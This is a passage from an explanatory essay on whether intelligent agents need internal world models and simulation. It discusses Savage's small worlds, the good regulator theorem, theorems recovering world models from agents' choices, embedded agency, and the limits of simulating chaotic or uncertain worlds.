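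The textbook adds that people may value following a habit or sticking to a plan, which would make the shortcut score higher. This may be true, but it can make the test too easy to pass. Suppose the traveller who drove values sticking with the first idea at 6. Driving now scores 76 and the train still scores 75, so driving no longer counts as a mistake. Without independent evidence that the traveller has this preference, someone could excuse almost any choice in the same way.

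The distinction between a test and a method therefore answers the objection for expected utility theory, but not for the simulation view. LeCun's architecture proposes a method in which the agent actually predicts outcomes and scores them. If an agent acting from habit can also pass the test, then passing it doesn't show that an agent has simulated anything, and the claim that simulation is necessary needs a separate argument.

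Some people expect sophisticated AI systems to pass the test anyway. They reason that an agent that fails it can be exploited. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap until it has the item it started with and less money. They conclude that sophisticated systems will probably avoid such losses, and so will probably maximise expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales argues that this reasoning fails, and suggests that a formal model of an AI's decision procedure is sometimes not what matters most. If he is right, it isn't safe to assume that an advanced agent will pass the test, let alone that it will do so by simulating and scoring.

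### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) did much to establish modern expected utility theory, called a simplified decision problem like the traveller's a small world. He contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who always followed the first would have to choose a single plan for their whole life, covering everything that might happen, which Savage thought was a ridiculous task for a human being. People instead leave most decisions until they arise, then pick out a small problem and consider their options within it.

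His best-known example has three options and two states. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, but wastes the other five and leaves no omelette if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other eggs but leaves a saucer to wash, and throwing it away may waste a good egg. This gives six combinations of option and state, which anyone could score.

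However, the outcomes in a small world aren't really final. "Misses the flight" sounds like the end of the matter, but what it is worth depends on what the traveller can do next. Suppose that a traveller with a car has an even chance of reaching another airport in time for a later flight, and that catching this flight is worth 60. Missing the first flight is then worth an average of 30 before subtracting the 10 for driving, so it scores 20 instead of −10:

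$$EU(\text{drive}) = 0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 20 = 76$$

Driving now beats the train, which still scores 75. If the traveller then remembers that parking will cost 3 whatever happens, driving falls to 73 and the train is better again. The traveller reached different answers by including different consequences, although no estimate in the original table was careless.

A small world is good enough for a decision if adding more detail wouldn't change which option comes out best. The traveller can't check this completely without considering the details that the small world was meant to leave out. The traveller can't just calculate which small world has the highest expected utility either, because that calculation needs its own model, which will also leave things out. Savage admitted that he couldn't give criteria for choosing a small world, and thought that the choice might always depend on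 judgment and experience.

This complicates the designer's defence. People can work with small worlds because they are often good at choosing them, but a robot with an equally small model may not be. The attack on the simulation view therefore gets some support, since a good choice depends partly on what happens before any scoring starts. But a traveller who remembers the other airport is using knowledge of the wider world to improve the small one. A broad model could be very useful for choosing what to simulate, even if the traveller never simulates most of it.

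### Options that nobody has listed

Savage's cook knows there are three things to do with the egg. Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, argue that a general-purpose agent can't expect to have such a list. Someone facing a real problem has to work out what is wrong and what might be done about it, which Wang and Hammer think is often far more important than choosing between the resulting options. An agent may have only a few basic movements, but it can combine them into infinitely many longer actions. Wang and Hammer conclude that decision-making is often "selective composition", which means building an option and deciding whether to use it.

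People make mistakes at this stage too. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who walks beside a highway because it doesn't occur to them to take the nicer route through the park. The walker may know about the park and prefer that route, and would take it if someone mentioned it.

The same could happen to the traveller. If the only reason for the flight is a one-hour meeting, a video call might score 90. The satisficer who drove without considering the train lost 5 points, but the traveller who chose the train after carefully comparing it with the car lost 15. Calculating more carefully can't recover any of those 15 points unless it leads the traveller to think of the call.

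LeCun's agent proposes its own actions, so it doesn't need a human to list them, but the small improvements it makes to a drive seem unlikely ever to turn the drive into a video call. To propose a call, the agent would probably have to start from the purpose of the journey.

Wang and Hammer describe an AI reasoning system, NARS, that does start from goals. If the traveller used its method, it would go roughly as follows:

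1. The traveller has the goal of being at the airport by noon.
2. The traveller looks for a belief about how to achieve it, and finds that someone who has a car and drives will get to the airport. Driving becomes a new goal, and so does having the car if it isn't already there.
3. The traveller weighs the evidence for and against driving. NARS records the share of the evidence that is favourable, called its frequency, and a measure of how much evidence there is, called its confidence. With $w$ pieces of evidence, the confidence is $w/(w+1)$. If three out of four pieces favour driving, the frequency is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.8.
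4. Other goals can change the result. If the traveller has promised to leave the car for someone else, this counts against driving. If the frequency falls too low, the traveller gives up on driving and can look for another way to get there.

NARS considers each possibility as it finds it and decides whether to pursue it. This resembles satisficing, except that NARS may pursue several possibilities for the same goal. If it has a full list of options and can take only one, it treats evidence for each as evidence against the others and can choose between them in the usual way.

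The method doesn't guarantee that the traveller will think of the video call. To do so, the traveller would have to start from the goal of attending the meeting and have a belief that connects calls with meetings. Wang and Hammer present NARS as proof that a theory of decision-making can do without a complete list of options, consistent probabilities, a single scoring function and enough computing power for every calculation. That wouldn't settle whether an agent built this way would choose better than one that simulates and scores outcomes.

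Their argument counts against the idea that evaluating actions just means scoring the outcomes of a given set of actions. It gives less support to the idea that an agent can do without a world model. NARS's beliefs describe only parts of a situation, but many of them are about what will happen if the agent does something. Without the belief that driving leads to the airport, the traveller in the example could not get from the goal of being there to the idea of taking the car.

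## Whether good action needs an internal model at all

The traveller who considers driving to the airport has to believe that the car will get them there. But a cricketer can apparently run and catch a high ball without any belief about where it will land, by following a rule that psychologists call the gaze heuristic.

### Acting without predicting

To catch a ball that is already high in the air, a fielder looks at it, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. If the angle is 45 degrees, the ball is always as far away along the ground as it is above eye level, so it drops to eye level just as it reaches the fielder. The fielder needs only this angle, whereas predicting the landing point would require the ball's speed, its spin and the strength of the wind. If a gust slows the ball, the angle changes and the fielder adjusts speed to correct it.

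The fielder fits Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. An agent that can look again doesn't need to store a description of what it would see, which would leave things out and go out of date.

This is good advice when the agent can observe what it needs in time to act. The fielder sees the angle change while there is still time to run, but the traveller can't see the traffic that will be on the road in an hour.

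Learned habits can deal with some of these cases, because they store how well past choices turned out. Suppose a commuter keeps a score for each of two routes and updates it after every journey:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{result} - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose a commuter keeps a score for each of two routes and, after each journey, moves the score of the route taken a fraction $\alpha = 0.1$ of the way towards the result. The left-hand route has a score of 50 and the right-hand route has 49. One morning roadworks delay the left-hand route and the result is 30. Its score falls to 48, so the next day the commuter turns right, without having stored anything about the roadworks. On a journey with many junctions, the commuter can move each junction's score towards the score of the next one. Over many journeys, a delay near the office then lowers the score of the first turning.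 An agent can learn in this way to act well long before the outcome arrives, without predicting it.

Some good action needs no world model. But the gaze heuristic doesn't help a player decide where to throw the ball after the catch, and the commuter's scores stop being useful when the office moves. The claim that an agent needs a world model is plausible only for agents with many goals, and some dispute it even for them. Richens and colleagues grant that model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks, which seems to support Brooks. They also cite growing evidence that these agents learn models implicitly, so the flexibility may come from a model that nobody designed. Several formal results address whether such flexibility requires a model.

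### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps something steady, such as a heating controller. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the paper has been cited over 1,700 times and that people still dispute whether it shows what its title says.

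For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, or in technical terms minimises its entropy. Suppose the weather outside and the heater setting together determine the temperature of a room. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Imagine a controller that on cold days sometimes picks a high setting, which brings the room to 20 degrees, and sometimes a low one, which brings it to 17.
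2. It could make the temperature more predictable by always picking whichever setting leads to the temperature that is already more common over all days.
3. So the best controller gets the same room temperature on every cold day.
4. If two settings would both produce that temperature, switching between them at random adds complexity for nothing. The simplest of the best controllers always picks the same one.
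5. Its setting is therefore a fixed function of the weather, and Conant and Ashby count such a function as a model of the weather.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the theorem's notion of a model silly. The proof assumes that the controller already sees the state of the system perfectly, so a controller that copies the outdoor thermometer onto its dial would count as a model. Richens and colleagues point out that a constant function would also count. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees all year by itself, a heater that is always off is a perfect regulator and, by this definition, a model of the weather. Predictability is also an odd standard, since a controller that keeps the room at exactly 5 degrees all winter does as well as one that keeps it at 20. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial. Others have still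 found it worth repairing, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends it to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

Wentworth shows that the proof still works if the controller has to infer the state from what it senses, provided that its senses give it enough information. But the proof then shows only that the best simple controller behaves exactly like one that first infers the state and then acts on it, not that it actually infers the state.

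He then looks for conditions under which it would have to. Picture a courier who reads a long traffic bulletin at eight o'clock, throws it away and keeps a short note. At nine the office phones with the day's delivery, and the courier chooses a route. Wentworth's four conditions, applied to the courier, are these:

1. The courier must choose the best route, given what the bulletin said.
2. The information arrives at two different times, so the courier has to keep some of it.
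3. Keeping information is costly, so the note must be as short as it can be without making any choice worse.
4. The phone call can set many different tasks. Whenever two bulletins justify different beliefs about the roads, at least one possible delivery has a different best route.

The note then has to give the probability, based on the bulletin, of each state the roads might be in. If it left any of this out, the courier would go wrong on some delivery, and anything more would be unnecessary. If there were only one possible delivery, the note could just read "turn left".

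The fourth condition seems the important one because it explains why an agent with many jobs needs a model but an agent with one job doesn't. The other conditions are demanding, because no real agent always chooses the best option or stores the least information possible. The note also describes the present state of the roads. To be a world model, it would have to cover what happens when the courier acts.

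Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated creatures and robots, have many examples of agents that do their jobs with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take these as a sign that Conant and Ashby's result doesn't easily generalise. They prove a different version, that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as if it had a model of its surroundings. This is probably the most one can say about all regulators, but because it applies to every regulator that works, it doesn't distinguish the fielder from someone who calculates the ball's path.

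### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove from an agent's level of performance that its choices must encode the true transition probabilities of its environment, to within a certain error. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in.

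A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and the number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, $n$. Sequences can combine into either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot has to judge which is more likely to work.

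The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, $\delta$, limits how far it falls behind the best possible agent on any goal up to depth $n$:

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best agent succeeds})$$

If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60 per cent of the time.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose the experimenter wants to know how likely a driver is to reach the airport in time, and the true probability is 0.8.

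1. The experimenter gives the driver an either-or goal. The driver can raise the left hand, then make ten drives and arrive in time on at most $k$ of them. Or the driver can raise the right hand, then make ten drives and arrive in time on more than $k$. (In the proof, any two of the agent's ordinary actions do the job of the hands.)
2. Once a hand is up, the driver can do nothing to improve the odds, because both goals require all ten drives. Everything depends on picking the likelier bet.
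3. The experimenter notes which hand goes up and repeats the question with larger values of $k$.
4. At some point the driver switches hands. That happens at about the median number of successes, and dividing it by the number of drives gives an estimate of the probability.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ arrivals in time | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | right hand |
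| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | right hand |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left hand |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | left hand |

A perfect driver switches at 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10, or 0.8. A driver with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse bet if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The only mistake this allows in the table is raising the right hand when $k$ is 8. If the driver makes it, the switch comes at 9 and the estimate is 0.9. So even a fairly poor agent's choices reveal a good deal about the probability. The experimenter can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole transition function.

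If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, the error is at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten drives make a goal of depth 21, because each drive adds two sub-goals and the raised hand adds one. With 25 drives the depth is 51. At that depth, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1 if the failure rate is 0, and by at most 0.2 if it is 0.75. An agent that might succeed only a quarter as often as the best one would still yield an estimate between 0.3 and 0.7. The bound shrinks slowly as the goals get deeper. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001, even for a perfect agent.

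The theorem guarantees least about rare events. If an accident closes the road on one day in a hundred, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability of an accident, so the agent could act as if accidents never happened. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents with limited horizons need only fairly sparse models that cover the common transitions. Yet the best argument for a world model was that it lets an agent foresee a mistake that would be fatal the first time, and many such mistakes involve rare events.

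The sub-goals in the proof are also unusual. Few people will ever have the goal of arriving in time on more than 12 of 25 drives. Answering such a question more or less means giving the probability of arriving in time, so it isn't surprising that an agent that does this well knows it. The proof needs only about $n$ of these questions for each transition, so it demands less than "all goals of depth $n$" suggests. Still, an agent could be good at most of what people want from it and bad at these questions, and the theorem would then imply nothing about whether it has a model.

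Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. Deeper goals helped little, and at depth 600 the error for the most experienced agents was 0.031. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own ignorance of their environment, which better-chosen goals can't remove.

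Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none strictly met the theorem's condition. The estimates were still good as long as the agents did well on average, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on worst-case performance in practice. But all the agents were model-based, meaning that they had learned explicit transition probabilities and planned with them. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. It provides no evidence that an agent trained without a model would acquire one, a claim that rests on the proof.

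### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem in the same paper partly supports Brooks. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if all its goals have to come true at the next step.

If two buttons open a door with the same probability, pressing either one is an optimal choice whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so nobody can learn the probability by watching which one the agent presses. More generally, an agent that only wants the best chance of an immediate result needs to know which action is most likely to produce it, but not how likely. For example, a traveller who only wants to catch a flight can choose the train over the car because it is more reliable, without knowing that the chances of arriving on time are 0.95 and 0.8.

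An agent that acts one step at a time can avoid knowing the probabilities only if its goals are simple as well as immediate, with no costs to weigh against the chances of success. In the original airport decision the train cost more than the car, so the traveller had to know roughly how much more reliable it was. Suppose someone offers the traveller a choice between a certain sum of money and £100 if the train arrives in time. If the train has a 95% chance of arriving in time, a traveller who cares only about the average payout and always chooses well will switch from the train to the certain sum at £95, so the switching point reveals the probability in a single step. Both long horizons and trade-offs between chances and costs can therefore force an agent to know the probabilities.

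### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the full state of their environment. Santiago Cifuentes removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent can get around the bets by choosing at random. In the driving example, the chances of "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" always add up to 1, so a driver who tosses a coin to decide which hand to raise succeeds exactly half the time, whatever the true probability is. Even the best driver can succeed at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5, despite knowing nothing about the road. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The experimenter then looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour the other bet.

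Random agents reveal less. For a probability of 0.5 and 25 drives, the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 for a perfect agent, and from 0.13 to about 0.28 for one with a failure rate of 0.4. Cifuentes compares this with programs that test whether a number is prime, where a method that uses random choices can rely on shallower mathematics than one that doesn't.

The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, suppose someone in a pitch-dark house has to bet on whether the kitchen door will stick on more than 12 of 25 tries. After betting, they can stumble about at random, because there is no time limit and anyone who wanders for long enough will try the kitchen door 25 times. They may never know that they have finished. The only skill is in placing the bet, which requires knowing how often the door sticks.

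Cifuentes acknowledges this oddity and lists ways the result might fail. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent in a completely dark world could be perfect without knowing anything about the house. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false. The theorem also assumes that the agent bets well, without explaining how an agent that had only ever been in the dark could have learned which door was sticking. The extension therefore closes a technical gap in the proof but adds little to the case that real agents, who see only part of the world, must have complete models of the rest.

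A further improvement simplifies the bets by having the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the chance of arriving on time is 0.8, the chance of arriving late once is 0.2. The chance of arriving on time seven times in a row is 0.21, and eight times in a row is 0.17. A perfect driver should therefore prefer seven successes to one failure, and one failure to eight successes. Those two choices alone show that the probability lies between about 0.797 and 0.812. Goals of this kind are closer to ordinary life than "at most 12 of 25", so it is more plausible that a generally capable agent would have to handle them.

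### When the environment changes

All these theorems concern an agent that faces new goals in a fixed environment. In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in the environment itself must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Suppose the departure board shows "delayed" exactly when the train is late. A traveller with the right transition probabilities knows how often the two go together and can pursue any goal that depends on them, but can't tell from the probabilities whether the late train changes the board or the board holds up the train. This makes no difference until an engineer switches the board off. Then a traveller who doesn't know which causes which might think the delays are over, while one who does still expects late trains.

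Richens and colleagues infer that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. People do both, at least some of the time. If human-level intelligence includes coping with new environments, the claim that an agent needs an internal model becomes stronger, because the agent must know what causes events as well as how often they occur. But "a large enough range of changes" is a demanding condition, and a person who has always lived in one town may never have met it.

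### Agents that know the world in pieces

The 2025 theorem assumes that one failure rate holds for every goal. In the most direct published criticism of the theorem, *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent meets this assumption. When an AI agent carries out a task on the web, for instance, success often depends on a single critical step, such as logging in or submitting a form, and errors elsewhere may not matter.

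As goals get longer without limit, an imperfect agent provably can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1. The proof covers agents whose choice depends only on the goal and the present state. For example, if an agent performs a step 99 per cent as reliably as the best agent, and a goal requires that step 100 times in a row, the agent succeeds only 37 per cent as often. At 500 repetitions, it succeeds less than 1 per cent as often.

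The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth, such as 51. But the new result weakens one conclusion that Richens and colleagues draw from it, that an agent with even a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals. Under the new result, imperfect agents of this kind don't maintain their failure rate on goals that long.

Lu and colleagues propose to examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition probability, check whether the agent does well on them, and if so "certify" that transition. For certified transitions they prove a different bound:

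$$|\hat p - p| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

With a probability of 0.5 and $n$ at 51, the new bound is 0.01 for a perfect agent, a tenth of the original bound. At a failure rate of 0.1 it is about 0.04, still much better than the original. At 0.4 it is 0.55, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The new bound is an improvement only for transitions that the agent handles well, which fits the idea that agents know some parts of the world better than others.

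They also tested the method in a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door where the agent's transitions had passed, and a pen and paper where they had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. So an agent's reliability can differ greatly between long tasks in the same maze. As in the earlier experiment, these agents planned with an explicit model, so the test can't show whether other kinds of agent would need one.

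To certify a transition with this method, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or records. The method can therefore confirm that an agent understands a part of the world that the tester also understands, but it can't by itself uncover a model of something unknown.

The transitions that fail the test matter more for the claim that good action needs an internal model. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good. For example, a driver who keeps taking a road that is usually blocked may believe that it is usually clear, or may know the truth and plan badly, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about transitions that fail the test.

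The theorems therefore don't imply that people have complete models of the world, since nobody does well on every goal in every part of it. A taxi driver who can reach any address in a city must have a lot of information about its streets, but this ability doesn't imply that the driver knows anything about tides.

### Having a model and simulating with it

An insurance clerk looks up each customer's premium in a price list. If the prices are good, an outsider who collects enough of them can work out how often different kinds of driver have accidents. The list contains that information, but the clerk never imagines a crash. Either somebody gathered the accident figures, or the company adjusted its prices through years of gains and losses until they were about right.

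The theorems show that a general agent's policy is like the price list. Richens and colleagues say that their proof establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. The gigantic table that could replace AIXI is an extreme case. An agent with such a table might do superbly on the either-or goals, and an experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from its answers, even though the agent only looks up the next entry. In the experiments too, the experimenter's procedure collected the answers and turned them into probabilities, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to be able to do the same.

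An older way of inferring a model from behaviour comes from Savage and other decision theorists, who proved that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, one can assign it probabilities and utilities that make every choice optimal. Richens and colleagues object that this may be possible even for an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their own theorem avoids this problem by comparing the agent's choices with the true probabilities. An agent is very unlikely to match those across many goals by luck, so the information must have come from experience, from its designers or from whatever else shaped it.

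Brooks is therefore wrong if he means that an agent can be competent at a wide range of long tasks without any information about how the world responds to its actions. He could still be right that no separate part of the agent holds this information and that the agent never simulates anything. An engineer who accepts the theorem could build an explicit world model, because the agent will need the information anyway, or train a policy directly without specifying where the information is stored. Richens and colleagues favour building an explicit model because they think it helps with planning and with learning from less data, but the theorem doesn't prove these claims about efficiency.

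To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. One method is to find the activity in a neural network that represents some feature of the world, such as the position of a box, and alter that activity. If the agent then steers around a place where there is no box, it is using the representation. This shows only that the agent uses a description of the present. To show that it simulates, researchers would have to find representations of future states and show that altering them changes what the agent does next.

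## How complete an internal simulation can be

When an agent simulates its options before acting, the simulation can leave out parts of the world, represent other parts in too little detail, assign inaccurate probabilities, or stop being useful after too few steps. These limits have different causes, and more computing power would reduce only some of them.

### An agent inside the world it models

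*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

An agent whose memory is a small part of the world has to leave most of the world out of its simulation. Suppose a world consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, and 20 of them make up the agent's memory. The memory can be in $2^{20}$ states, about a million, while the rest of the world can be in $2^{80}$. On average, each state of the memory has to stand for $2^{60}$ states of the rest of the world, or about a billion billion. The agent could record the rest of the world exactly only if its memory made up at least half of all the facts, and even then it would have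 no room for a complete description of itself.

An agent's limited memory mainly restricts how detailed its simulation can be. If a short rule generates everything that happens, the agent could store the rule. But to predict anything with it, the agent would have to run it, and the run would also have to fit in its memory.

A simulation of the whole world in full detail would have to include the agent running it, and so a second simulation inside the first, and so on without end. The agent can avoid this by representing itself roughly. For example, a traveller can predict "I'll find the gate when I get there" without simulating every glance at the signs.

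It is harder for an agent to predict the choice it is making now. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, wants as much money as possible, and reasons about itself by logical proof:

1. The agent looks for proofs about what it will get if it takes each note. If it can prove that the $5 note leads to more money, it takes that one. Otherwise it takes the $10.
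2. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5.
3. The statement would then be true. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true whatever the second half is, and it would be false that the agent takes the $10.
4. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove that too. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

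An agent can be worse at evaluating its actions because it knows so much about itself. LeCun's design avoids this problem by feeding possible actions into the world model without first predicting which one the agent will choose. Leaving out that prediction improves the model, but it becomes risky if other agents can predict the choice or are running the same program, because the choice is then connected to other things in the world.

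An agent remains smaller than its world however much computing power it has. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The World Is Bigger!* for agents inside a broad class of computational worlds. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of the grid could be an agent. The patch's capacity limits the agent however large the patch is, and the world around it has infinitely many states.

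The grid also shows why a longer simulation needs a model with wider scope. To predict one cell one step ahead, an agent has to know the current state of 9 cells. For two steps it needs a square of 25 cells, and for $k$ steps it needs $(2k+1)^2$. Even if the agent knows the game's rule perfectly, it needs 441 cells for 10 steps and 40,401 for 100.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent in such a world should never stop learning. Their conclusion depends partly on the goal they give the agent, which is to make its behaviour increasingly complex while keeping it predictable. An agent whose only goal was to open one door could stop learning once it had learned how.

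### Searching for the right model

These limits don't apply to AIXI because it is outside its world. But no computer can run AIXI, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever produce an output. *dreams of aixi* argues that a slightly modified version with a time limit is computable and still optimal.

But "computable" only means that a computer would finish eventually. There are $2^n$ $n$-bit programs. A computer that tested a billion billion programs every second would need about 40,000 years to test every 100-bit program. For 200-bit programs, each about as long as 25 letters of text, it would need about $5 \times 10^{34}$ years. One reader makes the same objection in a reply to the post, arguing that the universe has limited storage and time and isn't even big enough to simulate all possible stars.

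The objection rules out a search guaranteed to find the best model, but an agent might still find a good one. Newton discovered the law of gravity without listing every possible formula in order of length. An agent can likewise start with a rough model and improve it, although it then can't be sure that it hasn't missed a much better one.

Planning can take a long time even when an agent already has a simulator. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* analyses such an agent, which plans by sampling what might happen from its present state instead of working through every path. The time it needs still grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, and this is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem.

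### Errors that double at each step

An agent with a perfect model can also predict badly if its description of the present is slightly wrong. In some systems, such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the starting error is one millionth of the full range of possible values and doubles at each step, it reaches about a thousandth of the range after 10 steps. Because $2^{20}$ is just over a million, the error is as large as the range after 20 steps, and the prediction is no better than a guess.

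Halving the starting error buys only one more step:

| Starting error, as a share of the range | Steps until it fills the range |
|---|---|
| one thousandth | about 10 |
| one millionth | about 20 |
| one two-millionth | about 21 |
| one billionth | about 30 |
| one trillionth | about 40 |

To look 40 steps ahead instead of 20, the agent needs measurements a million times more accurate. A bigger computer won't help, because the calculations were already correct.

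Many systems don't behave like this. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started, so errors in its predicted position shrink. Averages can also be predictable when single events aren't. We can't forecast London's weather for a particular day next July, but we know that July will be warmer there than January.

An agent that can observe the world again as it acts, like a fielder running for a high ball, can correct the starting point of its simulation. Errors that grow as the simulation runs are therefore most serious when the agent can't revise its decision, as when it launches a rocket or starts a war.

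### Facts that nobody can deduce

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee uses examples including wars and rockets to answer a reader, Isaac King. King had argued that the real world resembles chess because both follow fairly simple deterministic rules, the laws of physics in the world's case, and the world just has far more possible moves. If so, an AI could become superhuman by practising in a simulated world, just as the program AlphaZero became superhuman at games by playing against itself.

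Lee accepts that simulation works for some simple tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand and a real cube, with some significant caveats. But he thinks simulation gets much harder for complex tasks. By 2021, Waymo's self-driving software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver but still had trouble following directions from police officers. To accurately simulate an officer directing traffic, he argues, the company would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as his body.

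This is a convincing argument that a simulator can't represent people in full detail, but human drivers can't either. They manage with rough predictions, such as that an officer with a raised palm wants them to stop. A car could do the same if its rough predictions were good enough.

Lee uses the example of a war to show that a simulation can lack facts it needs. If Xi Jinping wanted an AI to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan, the AI would have to know where Taiwan's troops were, whether Taiwan or its allies had secret weapons, how good morale was on each side, and whether the American public would favour intervention. It couldn't work out these facts from first principles, however much it calculated. China also can't stage practice invasions to check its simulator, as Waymo could check its own against millions of miles of real driving.

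An agent that is uncertain about the world could simulate several possibilities. If it had four unanswered yes-or-no questions, it could run all 16 combinations of answers and choose a plan that did well in most of them. But it would have to weight the combinations by their probabilities, and it would need evidence to estimate those. It might also leave out a fifth question that mattered more than the other four.

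Human generals also have to make decisions without these facts, so Lee's argument doesn't show that an AI would plan a war worse than people do. He grants that AI could improve the war games that armies already run. His argument is much stronger against the claim he is disputing, that practice in a simulated world can take an AI far beyond human performance.

The rocket example is about how much a simulation can cover. Rockets fail because someone orders a part that can't stand the temperature, leaves a step out of the launch checklist, or doesn't allow for fuel sloshing in the tank. Lee argues that to build a simulator that would predict such a failure, engineers would probably have to understand it well enough to avoid it.

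That is true of the missing checklist step, which won't appear in a simulator that has no checklist, but it is less convincing for the fuel. Sloshing can't appear in a simulator that treats fuel as a fixed weight, but it may appear in one that treats fuel as a liquid that can move, even if no one thought of it. Simulations can therefore reveal problems their designers didn't foresee, provided the model includes whatever causes them.

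The published replies are brief reader comments on Understanding AI that suggest arguments without fully developing them. One, apparently from King, agrees that even a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulations. He expects it to simulate more efficiently and accurately than human engineers, and thinks he and Lee differ mainly on how large the improvement would be. Someone on his side could add that a superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, and so need less new data. Neither side has shown empirically how much less it would need.

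Another reader suggests that one AI could simulate the world for another, like the game master in a role-playing game. The reader doubts that this would give the second AI better knowledge, though it could practise acting in different situations. The first AI's mistakes would limit how useful the practice is, and that AI might base its ideas of what usually happens on novels and films.

An inaccurate simulator may also help an agent collect the data it lacks. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) studies cases in which a policy learned in a simulator fails when a robot uses it in the real world. The robot can still use the same simulator to learn how to explore, meaning which things are worth trying. It still has to collect real data, as Lee argued, but the paper proves that for one class of problems this approach can take exponentially less real experience than either transferring the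 policy directly or learning without a simulator.

### A small error at every step

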